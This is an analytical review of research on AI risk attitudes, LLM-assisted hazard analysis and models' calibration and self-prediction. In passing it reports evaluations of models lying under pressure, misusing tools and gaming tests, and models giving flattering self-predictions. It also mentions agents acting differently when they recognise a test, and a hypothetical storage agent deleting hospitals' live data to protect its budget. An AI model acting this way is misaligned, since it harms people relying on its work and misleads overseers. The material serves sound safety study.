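Choosing a suitable risk attitude for an AI requires knowing what attitude it already has. Bier and colleagues list this as one of the open questions raised by Paté-Cornell's concern about AI recommendations. Researchers have tried to measure an AI's risk attitude with questionnaires, lotteries and simulated jobs.

Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models*, gave 12 models a questionnaire designed for people, which asks how likely the respondent is to do each of 50 risky things, such as dating a colleague or smoking a pack of cigarettes a day. Scores range from 20, the most cautious, to 100. Six of the models answered it five times, and their scores hardly changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always scored between 38 and 40, and the small model LLaMA 3.2-3b between 58 and 64. It is less clear what the scores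 mean, because a language model can't date a colleague or smoke. The models tested are also old by now.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, tested whether models can predict how much risk a particular person would take, as a proxy would need to do. They used surveys in which 1,307 people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing had chosen between lotteries. One question offered a sure payment of 8 or an even chance of 20 or 0.5. The researchers told GPT-4o and o1-mini each person's age, gender, education, income and city, and asked the models to answer as that person. Both models predicted more cautious choices than people had made, although o1-mini came closer. The predictions for Hong Kong and Nanjing were worse in Chinese than in English, even though Chinese was closer to the respondents' everyday language. The models had only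 a few demographic facts about each person, and an agent that had worked with someone for a year might do better.

The most informative experiment so far comes from *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave six models and 100 people three simulated jobs: flying a drone past obstacles in unpredictable wind, deciding how urgently a patient needs treatment, and dividing money between three investments of differing volatility. In each job, the participant rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive.

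Asking for both answers can distinguish a participant who misreads a danger from one who sees it and goes ahead anyway. Sun and colleagues fitted a curve to each participant's answers to show the average decision at each level of perceived danger. They used the average height of the curve, from 1 to 5, to measure risk attitude. Each model did every job 100 times under varying conditions.

In a separate test, each model faced identical conditions 30 times. Most were consistent, but to different degrees. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 perceived a similar level of danger, it made its most common decision 99.7% of the time. Grok 4 did so 80.3% of the time, and only 66% of the time in the medical job. Qwen3 Max made consistent decisions, but its perception of danger varied. Its ratings of the same drone conditions had a standard deviation of about half their average.

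Sun and colleagues then ranked the models in each job from 1, the most cautious, to 6, the most aggressive:

| Rank | Drone job | Patient and investment jobs (same order in both) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Grok 4 |
| 2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 3 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| 4 | Qwen3 Max | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 5 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3 Max |
| 6 | Grok 4 | GPT-5.2 |

Five of the six models keep the same order of caution in all three jobs. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most cautious with patients and money and the most aggressive with the drone. Sun and colleagues calculate that chance would produce such agreement among the other five only 1.7% of the time, but they left Grok 4 out after seeing that it did not fit, so that figure is too low. With all six models, the patient and investment rankings still agree perfectly, but the drone ranking has a correlation of only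 0.33 with each of them, which could easily be chance.

The drone job may also be a poor measure of caution. Sun and colleagues treated moves up or down as cautious and moves towards the goal as aggressive. But the wind pushed the drone forwards or backwards along its route, and moving up or down does not correct for that. Participants also rated the danger after the flight, when they already knew how it had gone. So Grok 4 may be inconsistent in its attitude to risk, or the drone job may have measured something else.

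The 100 people ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, while the six models fell within a narrow band near the human average. Sun and colleagues think that training on human feedback pushes models towards an average attitude. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and a sample of six will usually span a narrower range than a sample of 100. Sun and colleagues also call capability and risk attitude "orthogonal", but the experiment did not measure capability. Nor does it support Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is about goals rather than caution.

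### From stable answers to conduct

Stable answers make it possible to choose a suitable model for a job and to notice when an update has made it more reckless. The agreement between the patient and investment jobs also suggests that caution in one setting can carry over to another. Relying on this is risky, though, because a company that had tested Grok 4 only on investments would have wrongly expected it to pilot a drone carefully.

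A ranking does not show whether any of the models is cautious enough for a given use. The most cautious of six models could still take more risk than a hospital would accept, and the most aggressive could be suitable for sorting holiday photos. Judging whether a model is cautious enough requires comparing its decisions with a risk criterion that people have chosen.

The experiments also leave out the choice that mattered most in the storage example. In the medical job, the model was told to care about the patient and was penalised more for underrating an emergency than for overrating one. In the investment job, it was told to assess the market's risk. None of the jobs gave the model a narrow target while someone else bore most of the loss. A model could therefore be the most cautious of the six in every job and still delete the hospitals' orders to protect a storage budget.

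None of these tests involved real stakes, which can change how people behave. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an experiment in which the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury offered people gambles for real and for imaginary money. People were more cautious with real money. Raising the stakes made them more cautious still, but only when the money was real. A language model has no money to lose, so it may not show the same pattern. But its behaviour could change for other reasons, such as a deadline or the prospect of having to repeat a long series of steps. Sun and colleagues reset each model's memory between trials, so their results do not cover pressures that build up over a long task.

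Records of what agents do would be better evidence. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that developers of AI travel assistants publish how many flights users miss and how long users wait in airports. Developers of storage agents could similarly publish how often the agents copy a volume that might be live before deleting it, with separate figures for cases where other people would bear the loss.

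## Finding the hazards

Once people have decided which losses matter, somebody has to find the hazards that could lead to them. If a hazard is missing from the list, nobody will estimate its likelihood or build a safeguard against it. Listing hazards that are not real does less harm, but it takes up reviewers' time and can hide the entries that matter.

Language models produce long lists quickly. It is harder to establish how many of the entries are sound and what the lists leave out.

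### Long lists of uneven quality

*How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* gives the full results of the product-safety test that Bier and colleagues described. In November 2023, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams asked ChatGPT 3.5 about six types of product with a history of recalls: fire extinguishers, dehumidifiers, hammers, window blinds, dry-erase boards and bath toys. They asked how each product could fail or injure someone, then requested an FMEA table, mitigations, and advice for designers, users and regulators. Thirteen product-safety professionals completed 24 assessments, none for bath toys, rating the answers from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

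| What the experts rated | Average rating | Rated good or better |
|---|---|---|
| List of failures: completeness | 3.38 | 79% |
| List of failures: accuracy | 3.25 | 71% |
| Mitigations: completeness | 3.13 | 71% |
| Mitigations: accuracy | 3.25 | 71% |
| Severity scores | 2.58 | 46% |
| Likelihood scores | 2.35 | 30% |
| Scores for how hard a failure is to detect | 2.30 | 35% |
| Advice for users | 3.13 | 67% |
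| Advice for designers | 2.71 | 54% |
| Advice for regulators | 2.46 | 42% |

ChatGPT did best at listing failures and worst at quantifying them, but even its lists had serious gaps. One expert pointed out that its analysis of fire extinguishers left out the pressure vessel, which is so critical that outside inspectors have to check it regularly. ChatGPT also confused failures with their causes. It listed a slippery grip as a way for a hammer to fail, but that is only one possible cause of the actual failure, losing hold of the hammer. A designer who followed that analysis might improve the grip and overlook the other causes.

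ChatGPT suggested 114 mitigations, of which 63 would remove the hazard, 17 would guard against it and 34 relied on warnings or training. This mix is respectable because safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard where they can. But some suggestions were absurd, such as building eye protection into a hammer or keeping a fire extinguisher wherever people use whiteboard markers.

The experts often disagreed with each other, and they had no human analysis to compare with ChatGPT's, so the ratings do not show whether a person would have done better. Collier and colleagues also gave the same prompts to GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. Each found some failures that the others missed, and none found them all.

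A list of hazards can also look right when most of it is wrong. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, had GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model each carry out a full HAZOP alone, using the same diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments. All four produced worksheets that closely resembled one by human experts, with similarity scores above 86%, but only 19% to 37% of the accident scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of which fewer than 13 would be valid even at the top of that range.

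HAZOP worksheets reuse guide words and stock phrases, which may explain how a worksheet can resemble an expert's without describing events that could happen in the plant. The safeguards were also mostly procedures for people to follow, rather than equipment such as a relief valve, which would still work if the operator forgot the procedure.

STPA is harder still for a model working alone, because the analyst has to think about the whole system and each step depends on the one before. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) tested ChatGPT and Gemini on STPA and on FRAM, a method for examining how normal variations in everyday work can combine to cause an accident. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers, but neither model reasoned about the system as a whole or built properly on its own earlier answers. If a model loses track of earlier steps in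 an STPA, it can end up proposing safeguards that have no connection to the losses identified at the start.

Older tests had found similar weaknesses. In *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a set of workshop slides, ChatGPT lists the failure of a satellite's onboard processor as a hazard, but in STPA a hazard is a state of the whole satellite, such as flying too close to another one. ChatGPT still described the list as following the STPA guidelines. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, checked ChatGPT's analyses of water heaters word by word. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for a simple heater to 17% for a more complex one.

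Human help may make a large difference. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, applied STPA to a car's emergency braking and to a system for managing electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT might be too unreliable to use without human intervention, but were more hopeful about careful use. Sujan, Slater and Crumpton, in *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, discussed healthcare and aviation cases with ChatGPT and Google's Bard (later Gemini) in conversation, and saw opportunities for safety analysts. These studies support using AI as an assistant, but an agent that assesses its own next action usually has no expert beside it to notice what it has missed.

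### More recent tests

The models named so far are old, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. But published evaluations lag behind new models, and many are weak. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers from 2023 to 2026 on language models in safety engineering. Of these, 38 relied mainly on writing a good prompt, and another 26 discussed ideas without fully putting them into practice. The prompt-based studies often reported that the models missed rare hazards, produced vague or duplicate entries, and suggested weak mitigations.

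Gangopadhyay and colleagues also warn that many studies use public examples. A model may have been trained on a published analysis of an emergency brake, so it could produce a good list of hazards from memory. They recommend testing on private or newly written cases. An agent's own deployment is such a case, since nobody has published an analysis of this company's storage.

In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) used a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.1, to analyse how a nuclear plant's operators might make mistakes after a steam generator tube ruptures. Two experts in the method reviewed the analysis, which showed substantial knowledge of the field. However, the model had also written the accident scenarios, so the test provides little evidence of whether it would notice something missing from a real plant's documents.

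Speed is the clearest advantage. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a system that can fill about 200 rows of a HAZOP worksheet in 20 minutes. Because few industrial HAZOPs are available to check against, Liang and Sin relied on comparisons between different set-ups and on experts' opinions. If a reviewer needed three minutes per row, checking 200 rows would take ten hours. If only 37% were valid, the best rate in Lee and colleagues' test, the reviewer would have to remove 126 of them. Reading the AI's draft first can also narrow the reviewer's own thinking.

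Software can also generate hazardous scenarios for AI agents. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) presents 1,072 scenarios in which an agent could act safely or dangerously, 960 of them expanded automatically. Two people checked 160 of these, ten for each of 16 kinds of risk. They agreed on whether a scenario was good enough in 147 cases, and noted specific problems in only 13. This suggests that most of the scenarios were coherent and realistic, but the check can't show whether the 16 kinds leave out other risks.

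### An AI tool that analyses itself

In these studies, a model examines something other than itself. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA, then applied the tool to its own design. That design consists of the language models, a set of automatic checks, a program that compares answers from different models, a gate that can block a finished report, and an engineer on call.

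The model first reads a description of the tool and lists the losses, the hazards and who or what controls each part. Then an ordinary program creates four blanks for every command on the model's list, one for each of the four ways a command can be unsafe in STPA. The model must fill in each blank with an unsafe action or explain why none applies, so it cannot skip any of the four. Finally, the model writes a rule to prevent each unsafe action.

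For example, one command is to distribute the report. Emailing it while the automatic checks still show errors would be unsafe, so the rule blocks the email until the errors are gone or the engineer has written down a reason for sending it anyway. The analysis also covers unlogged calls to the model, changes in the model's version between runs, and a system description that somebody has altered to influence the result.

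Tetteh and colleagues derived 29 principles from this analysis. Twenty-one concern how to write a sound analysis, such as not inventing safety standards, and eight concern the governance of the tool, such as keeping a log. They then ran the self-analysis with different models to see whether the same principles would emerge. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together matched 18 of the 21 writing principles and all eight governance principles. A weaker pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, matched only 12 writing principles and three governance principles. Tetteh and colleagues conclude that the main limit was the models' ability.

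That conclusion is doubtful. The prompt already contained all 29 principles, so the models did not have to discover them. A "match" also meant only that a program had found certain words in the analysis. Other runs in the same study give a different picture of the eight governance principles:

| What the models analysed | Models | Principles in the prompt? | Governance principles matched |
|---|---|---|---|
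| The tool itself | Stronger pair | Yes | 8 of 8 |
| The tool itself | Weaker pair | Yes | 3 of 8 |
| The tool itself | Weaker pair | No | 6 of 8 |
| The tool itself, with a longer description | Weaker pair | Yes | 8 of 8 |
| A car brake, a drug pump and a drone's landing system | Weaker pair | Yes | 0 of 8 |

The weaker pair did better without the principles, although the gap shrank over three repeats, to an average of 4.7 without them and 3.0 with them. The weaker pair also matched all eight when the tool's description grew from 227 words to 490, with more detail about the same parts. The stronger pair's advantage may therefore come partly from writing more text, which gives the word-matching program more to find. An earlier trial had reached full coverage only with the complete set of principles in the prompt, but Tetteh and colleagues report that this result disappeared when they repeated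 the test under fixed settings.

The brake, the pump and the drone had no matches, so long safety analyses do not produce matches automatically. The stronger pair also matched all eight principles for a second AI tool, a code reviewer, even though the tool's description never mentioned logs or model versions. But the prompt again included the principles, and a model that has just read about logging is more likely to mention it when analysing an AI tool than when analysing a brake.

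As a check, Tetteh and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge the weaker pair's analyses. For the run without any principles, GPT-4o found two of the eight, while the word-matching program had found six. Across all 29 principles, agreement between the two methods was 0.39, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. No safety engineers scored the same analyses, so there is no good way to tell which count was more accurate.

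The strongest result is about the quality of the written analysis. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests meant to provoke particular faults, such as a made-up citation or an overconfident conclusion. Adding the 21 writing principles to a prompt that had no principles raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, and the share of answers with full marks from 10% to 80%. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference, and adding the eight governance principles did not raise the score. Specific instructions evidently help, although the same team wrote both the principles and the marking scheme. The experiment did not measure whether the AI found more of its own hazards.

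### A human analysis for comparison

Mylius's STPA of an AI research agent, described earlier, covers more of the surrounding organisation. Its map of the system has 14 entries, including the agent's user, the human auditor and the developers who maintain the safeguards, while the self-analysing tool has five controllers, only one of them a person. Mylius therefore finds causes among people and organisations as well as in the software. For example, security staff may lack the authority to insist on a shutdown when research managers object.

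The agent in Mylius's case may be untrustworthy, so the analysis also has to consider what the agent might be trying to do. None of the 29 principles from Tetteh and colleagues concerns the model's own goals.

This does not show that people are better at the task, because the two analyses cover different systems and nobody has counted the hazards that either one missed. Mylius assumes that earlier work has supplied the list of hazards, and all six losses in the analysis are losses to the AI company. Mylius notes that a fuller version might add losses to others, such as damage to national security. The tool might also have covered more people if its description had mentioned them.

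### Why nobody can prove that a list is complete

Filling in four blanks for every command is a good way to avoid oversights, but it works only for commands the analyst has thought of. Consider the storage agent's command to delete the volume. If the agent never gives the command, the database runs out of room. If it gives the command for the wrong volume, it destroys live orders. If it gives the command too early, the copy is not finished, and if the deletion stops halfway, it leaves a damaged volume that may look intact. That fills all four blanks, but suppose a billing program also reads the volume and nobody has told the agent. The program is not on the agent's map, so it gets no blanks, and nothing in the finished table shows that it is missing.

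Different models can produce very different maps. Given the same description of the tool and the same settings, GPT-4o listed 48 unsafe actions and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 248, even though both lists went through a procedure that guarantees four answers for every command. The longer list is not necessarily five times as good, since it may contain more repeats and errors.

An analyst would need a complete map of the system and a complete account of the conditions it will meet to prove that a list of hazards is complete. Engineers might come close to having both for a brake on a test track. A general-purpose agent will meet users, software and requests that did not exist when its developer released it, and some hazards arise only when several of these combine. A further search may find a missing hazard, but a search that finds none does not prove the list is complete. Gangopadhyay and colleagues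 therefore set a more modest goal for medical devices of covering more hazards and showing reviewers the remaining uncertainty.

Accident records can fill some gaps, but they are also incomplete. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a system for generating hazard scenarios from voluntary aviation incident reports. Such reports over-represent hazards that have already occurred, that somebody noticed and that the people involved survived. The researchers also judged how realistic a scenario was by its similarity to past events. This helps to filter out nonsense, but it would give a low score to a realistic accident unlike any before it.

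Analysts can sometimes estimate how many hazards they have missed by using the method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one analyst finds 40 hazards and another, working independently, finds 30, of which 20 are also on the first list. The first analyst found two-thirds of the second analyst's hazards, so a reasonable guess is that the first found two-thirds of all the hazards, which would put the total at about 60. The two lists together contain 50, so about ten are still missing.

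Now suppose the second analyst is a copy of the first, and 28 of its 30 hazards are already on the first list. The same calculation gives a total of about 43, and the two lists together contain 42, so the analysis looks almost complete. There could still be 60 hazards, including 18 that neither copy can find.

Using different models helps only if they have different blind spots. The four systems that Collier and colleagues compared found different failures. But when Tetteh and colleagues combined the self-analyses of four models from three companies, together they matched 17 of the 21 writing principles and all eight governance principles, exactly what Claude Sonnet 4 had matched alone.

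### Hazards a system may not see in itself

An AI may find it especially hard to detect a flaw in its own goals. STPA starts with losses, and an agent that cares only about the storage budget might list overspending as the only one. It could then complete the rest of the analysis correctly and never mention the hospitals. If people name the losses, as Leveson and Thomas require, the agent will have to consider the hospitals. But its goal will still be flawed and could lead to harm that those people didn't think to name.

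Language models are trained on many texts about AI systems with badly chosen goals, so a model asked to list its own hazards can easily write that it might pursue the wrong goal. That is true of any AI and gives the operator nothing to fix. A more useful finding would be, for example, that an agent gives too little weight to other people's data when storage space is short. The agent is unlikely to discover this flaw if it judges its conduct by its own priorities.

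Other hazards are hard for an agent to see. An agent that deletes one of two backups may not know that another copy of the same model is deleting the other. Its records may end with the task, hours before a hospital discovers that an order is missing. It may also fail to notice that its reports have become so reassuring that the manager no longer reads them. Shared logs and later feedback would help with the first two problems, but somebody would have to watch the manager to discover the third.

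Researchers could test for these blind spots directly by training one model with a known flaw, such as a reward for freeing storage space that ignores lost data, and a second model without it, then asking both to list their own hazards. If the flawed model listed the flaw no more often than the other did, its list would probably reflect general knowledge about AI rather than knowledge of itself. Tetteh and colleagues instead had the models look for weaknesses in machinery that the prompt described.

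## Estimating how likely and how severe a failure is

Before an agent can use a list of hazards to decide what to do, somebody must estimate how likely each hazard is to cause a loss and how bad the loss would be. In Collier and colleagues' product-safety test, experts rated ChatGPT's numerical scores well below its lists of failures. Other researchers have since compared the ratings that newer models and human professionals gave to the same cases.

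### Ranking risks and rating them

Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, invented a supplier and its answers to 18 questions about its computer security. In one answer the supplier says its inventory covers about 85% of its software, and in another it says every device has antimalware protection. Fifty professionals and five models (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1) rated the risk in each answer from 0 to 10. Each model rated every answer five times, and the researchers averaged its ratings.

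The models' average rating was 1.94 and the professionals' was 3.60. Yet the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. For example, both groups rated the incomplete software inventory as the biggest risk, the professionals at 5.5 and the models at 4.3.

Ratings can agree in this way and still be too low, because correlation ignores their overall level. Halving every rating, or taking two points off each, leaves the correlation unchanged. Ratings that are too low can still identify the greatest risk, but they are unreliable for deciding whether a risk is high enough to require action.

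The storage agent could make the same kind of error. Its $400 copy is worth making whenever the chance of loss is above 1 in 5,000. Suppose three volumes have chances of 1 in 100, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 100,000 of being live, and the agent's estimates are all ten times too low. It still ranks the volumes correctly, which would be enough if it only had to choose which one to copy first. It also correctly copies the first and deletes the third. But it puts the second at 1 in 20,000 and deletes it without a copy, although the expected loss is $1,000.

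Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk, but the supplier is imaginary, so nobody knows the correct ratings. The professionals also disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 2.44, which is larger than the gap of 1.66 between their average rating and the models'. Only 21 of the 50 worked in information security. Senior staff and specialists gave an average rating of 3.87. The others averaged 3.12, which is close to ChatGPT's 2.92. Pinto and colleagues write that every model differed significantly from the less senior group, but the p-value for ChatGPT in their table is 0.32, so that difference could easily be chance.

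Still, the senior staff may have had a good reason for their higher ratings. The supplier's answers were mostly reassuring, and people who have read many such questionnaires may have learned to distrust such answers. A model that takes them at face value could make the same mistake when it reads its own logs.

Machinery safety has cases with agreed answers. Under the ISO 13849 standard, an engineer decides whether an injury would be slight or serious, whether people are near the hazard rarely or often, and whether they could avoid it. These three choices determine how dependable the machine's safety controls must be, on a scale from a to e. Grade e is for serious injuries from hazards that people are often near and can hardly avoid.

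*Empirical Evaluation of Reasoning LLMs in Machinery Functional Safety Risk Assessment* (2025) tested six models on hazards worded like the standard and on hazards that engineers had described freely. When the prompt included the classification rules, the models classified the first kind almost perfectly and the second reliably. They reliably identified the rare grade e hazards only with these prompts. When they reasoned step by step without the rules, their answers were less stable, took two to ten times as long and were often too high. Models can therefore err towards pessimism as well as optimism, and a clear rule can correct both kinds of error. But the rule only turns a description into a grade, so somebody still has to find out how often workers reach into the machine. The storage agent has neither a rule nor a ready-made description of its hazard.

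### Predicting success at a task

An agent estimating its own risk also has to judge its own abilities. Researchers test this by asking a model how likely it is to complete a task and then checking whether it does. A well-calibrated model completes about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software repairs. A second copy of the same model then inspected each repair and estimated the chance that it worked. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked one large model and two small ones for a forecast before they started command-line tasks.

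| Model | Task and time of forecast | Actual success rate | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Software repair, afterwards | 35% | 38 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software repair, afterwards | 22% | 55 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software repair, afterwards | 27% | 34 points |
| GLM-5.2 (large) | Command-line task, beforehand | 73% | 13 points |
| Tmax-9B (small) | Command-line task, beforehand | 55% | 22 points |
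| Qwen3.5-9B (small) | Command-line task, beforehand | 42% | 38 points |

On one task from a harder set, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 each estimated their chance of success at 88%. Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times. Across the harder set, all three models lowered their forecasts, but their success rates fell further, so the overestimates grew by two or three points. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern across a range of tests, with models most overconfident on hard ones and underconfident on the easiest. This is a problem for risk analysis, because an agent most needs a good estimate when the case is hard.

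Suvarna and colleagues also calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 on the easier set, the best of the three. But using GLM-5.2's 73% success rate as the forecast for every task would have scored about 0.20.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model it tested was overconfident on 1,140 short programming tasks, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could do. Barkan and colleagues then offered models nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a working program and charging $1 for a failure. They chose the tasks so that a model could do about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and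 soon accepted only about half the contracts, which raised its profits. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero.

The models chose roughly rationally given their own estimates, so they lost money mainly because those estimates were too high. Likewise, a storage agent could weigh its options well and still delete the hospitals' orders if its estimates were wrong. It might also learn more slowly than Sonnet did, because Barkan and colleagues told the models immediately whether they had failed, whereas a hospital may take days to notice a missing order.

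Overconfidence is easier to correct when there is a record of results. Kaddour and colleagues found that asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs first reduced its overconfidence, but for GPT-5.2-Codex this lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs almost equally. It cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 42 points to 30, while statistically adjusting the original estimates using the known results cut it to 1. However, the adjustment could not show which repairs were bad. Given one repair that worked and one that failed, GPT-5.2-Codex had originally rated the working one higher only 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

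Overconfidence does not always fall as models become more capable. In Barkan and colleagues' tests on short programming tasks, overconfidence fell steadily with capability among the Claude models, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

A model's forecasts can be accurate on average even if it can't predict how long a particular task will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 how long they would take to recreate various computer programs, and both usually answered about an hour and a half. Opus 4.8 forecast 99 minutes on average and took 85, so it looks well calibrated, while GPT-5.5 forecast 72 and took 17.5. But on the tasks that Opus 4.8 finished within 25 minutes, its forecasts were as far off as GPT-5.5's. Opus 4.8 apparently gave much the same answer whatever the task, and that answer was close to the time it usually took.

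### Predicting behaviour

A failed repair is usually harmless, so forecasts of success are only a rough substitute for estimates of risk. Whether a model can predict when it would do something harmful is more relevant.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour, using nine existing evaluations that cover behaviour such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and gaming a test. They measured how often each of 12 model versions showed each behaviour under different conditions, then asked it to predict those rates. In one evaluation, a user disputes a correct answer, and the researchers count how often the model gives in on each subject. Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of 0% for every subject.

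The researchers also asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". If models had special knowledge of themselves, they should have done better on the questions about themselves. They did not:

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's actual behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
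| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the rates that models predicted from a description were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A supplier that cannot test its storage agent would therefore do better to ask it how often agents of this kind delete live data than how often it would do so itself.

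In some of the evaluations, the models behaved almost alike, which left little for each to know about itself and could explain the poor results there. But in the evaluations about following an organisation's rules while using tools, most of the measurable variation was specific to each model. After Blandfort and Pawar allowed for what the models had in common, models' predictions about themselves when given the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with their behaviour, which leaves room for a little self-knowledge. The larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones, although the test was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

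### What a model could know about itself

A model could in principle have information that an outsider lacks. When it decides whether a storage volume is disposable, its internal calculations may favour "backup" only slightly over "live data", even if its written answer sounds certain. If it could report how close the decision was, its operator would learn something the answer alone does not reveal.

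Some evidence suggests that models have such access. Blandfort and Pawar cite Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict features of their own responses and took the models' success as a sign of privileged self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar also cite Lindsey, at Anthropic, who reported that models have some awareness of their internal activity and that more capable models have more of it.

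Everything that produces a single response is present in the model when it responds. But a tendency, such as how often the agent would delete a live volume, depends on what the agent would do in thousands of situations, most of which it is not considering when somebody asks. It would have to imagine those situations and work out its behaviour in each, or consult a record. People have similar difficulty predicting how they would behave in a fire, although they can at least remember earlier emergencies. A model usually remembers nothing from other conversations unless somebody gives it the record.

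A model without a record can still answer fluently by drawing on its training text, which describes AI assistants as helpful, careful and sometimes overconfident. Blandfort and Pawar think this is the most likely source of the generic self-descriptions, since ordinary training does not reward a model for tracking its own habits. A storage agent might write "I would always verify before deleting" because careful assistants in its training text do so.

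Giving a model a record of its past behaviour helps, but the model has no special advantage in interpreting that record. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models these records, the correlation rose to 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached 0.28.

Training a model on its own record improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the model's behaviour, so the model was partly describing its earlier behaviour. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) raises a similar concern that training a model to predict whether it will answer correctly may alter the ability being assessed.

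### Why rare, severe failures are the hardest to estimate

Researchers could tell from 100 repairs that GPT-5.2-Codex was overconfident, because it failed about 65 of them. But they would learn almost nothing from 100 deletions about a failure that happens once in 5,000.

The usual ways of scoring forecasts also stop being useful when failures are rare. Suppose one deletion in 5,000 destroys live data. An agent that correctly forecasts a 0.02% risk every time gets an average Brier score of 0.00019996, while one that always forecasts zero risk gets 0.0002. These scores are nearly identical, but only the first agent has a reason to consider backing up the data before deleting it.

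Testing is an alternative to trusting the agent's estimate. Suppose the supplier wants to show that the agent's failure rate is below 1 in 5,000, so that it can let the agent delete volumes without copying them. If each deletion has the same chance p of causing a loss, and the deletions are independent, then the chance of no losses in n deletions is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

At a rate of 1 in 5,000, there is a 55% chance of getting through 3,000 deletions without a loss. A clean record of that length is therefore weak evidence that the true rate is lower. By the usual standard of 95% confidence, the record must be so long that an agent with a rate of 1 in 5,000 would have only a 5% chance of achieving it. That means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p). The top of the fraction is almost exactly −3, and when p is small, the bottom is almost exactly −p, so:

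n ≈ 3 ÷ p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the rate is probably below 1 in 5,000 takes about 15,000 deletions (3 × 5,000) without a loss. After only 1,000 deletions without a loss, the supplier can conclude only that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, a limit 15 times too high for its purpose.

At ten deletions a day, the test would take about four years. A single loss during the test would raise the number of deletions needed to about 23,700. Even an agent ten times safer than necessary would have a 26% chance of at least one loss in 15,000 deletions. If the developer updated the model during those four years, the earlier results might no longer apply.

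Simulation is much faster, since copies of the agent can work through thousands of invented volumes overnight. But the invented volumes would have to resemble real ones, and the agent would have to behave as it does at work, which it may not do if it recognises a test. The supplier would also have to decide how many of the invented volumes were live, though the real number is part of what it wants to find out.

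Splitting the estimate in two, as engineers do with rare accidents, can make the task easier. Suppose the company's records show that 1 in 100 volumes that look like old backups is live. If the agent fails to recognise 1 in 50 of the live ones, the overall failure rate will be about 1 in 5,000. To show that the agent misses fewer than 1 in 50, the supplier can test it on live volumes alone. By the rule of three, 150 are enough if it recognises all of them. But the estimate also depends on the records being accurate. If 1 in 10 such volumes is live, the real risk will be ten times higher, however well the agent did in the test.

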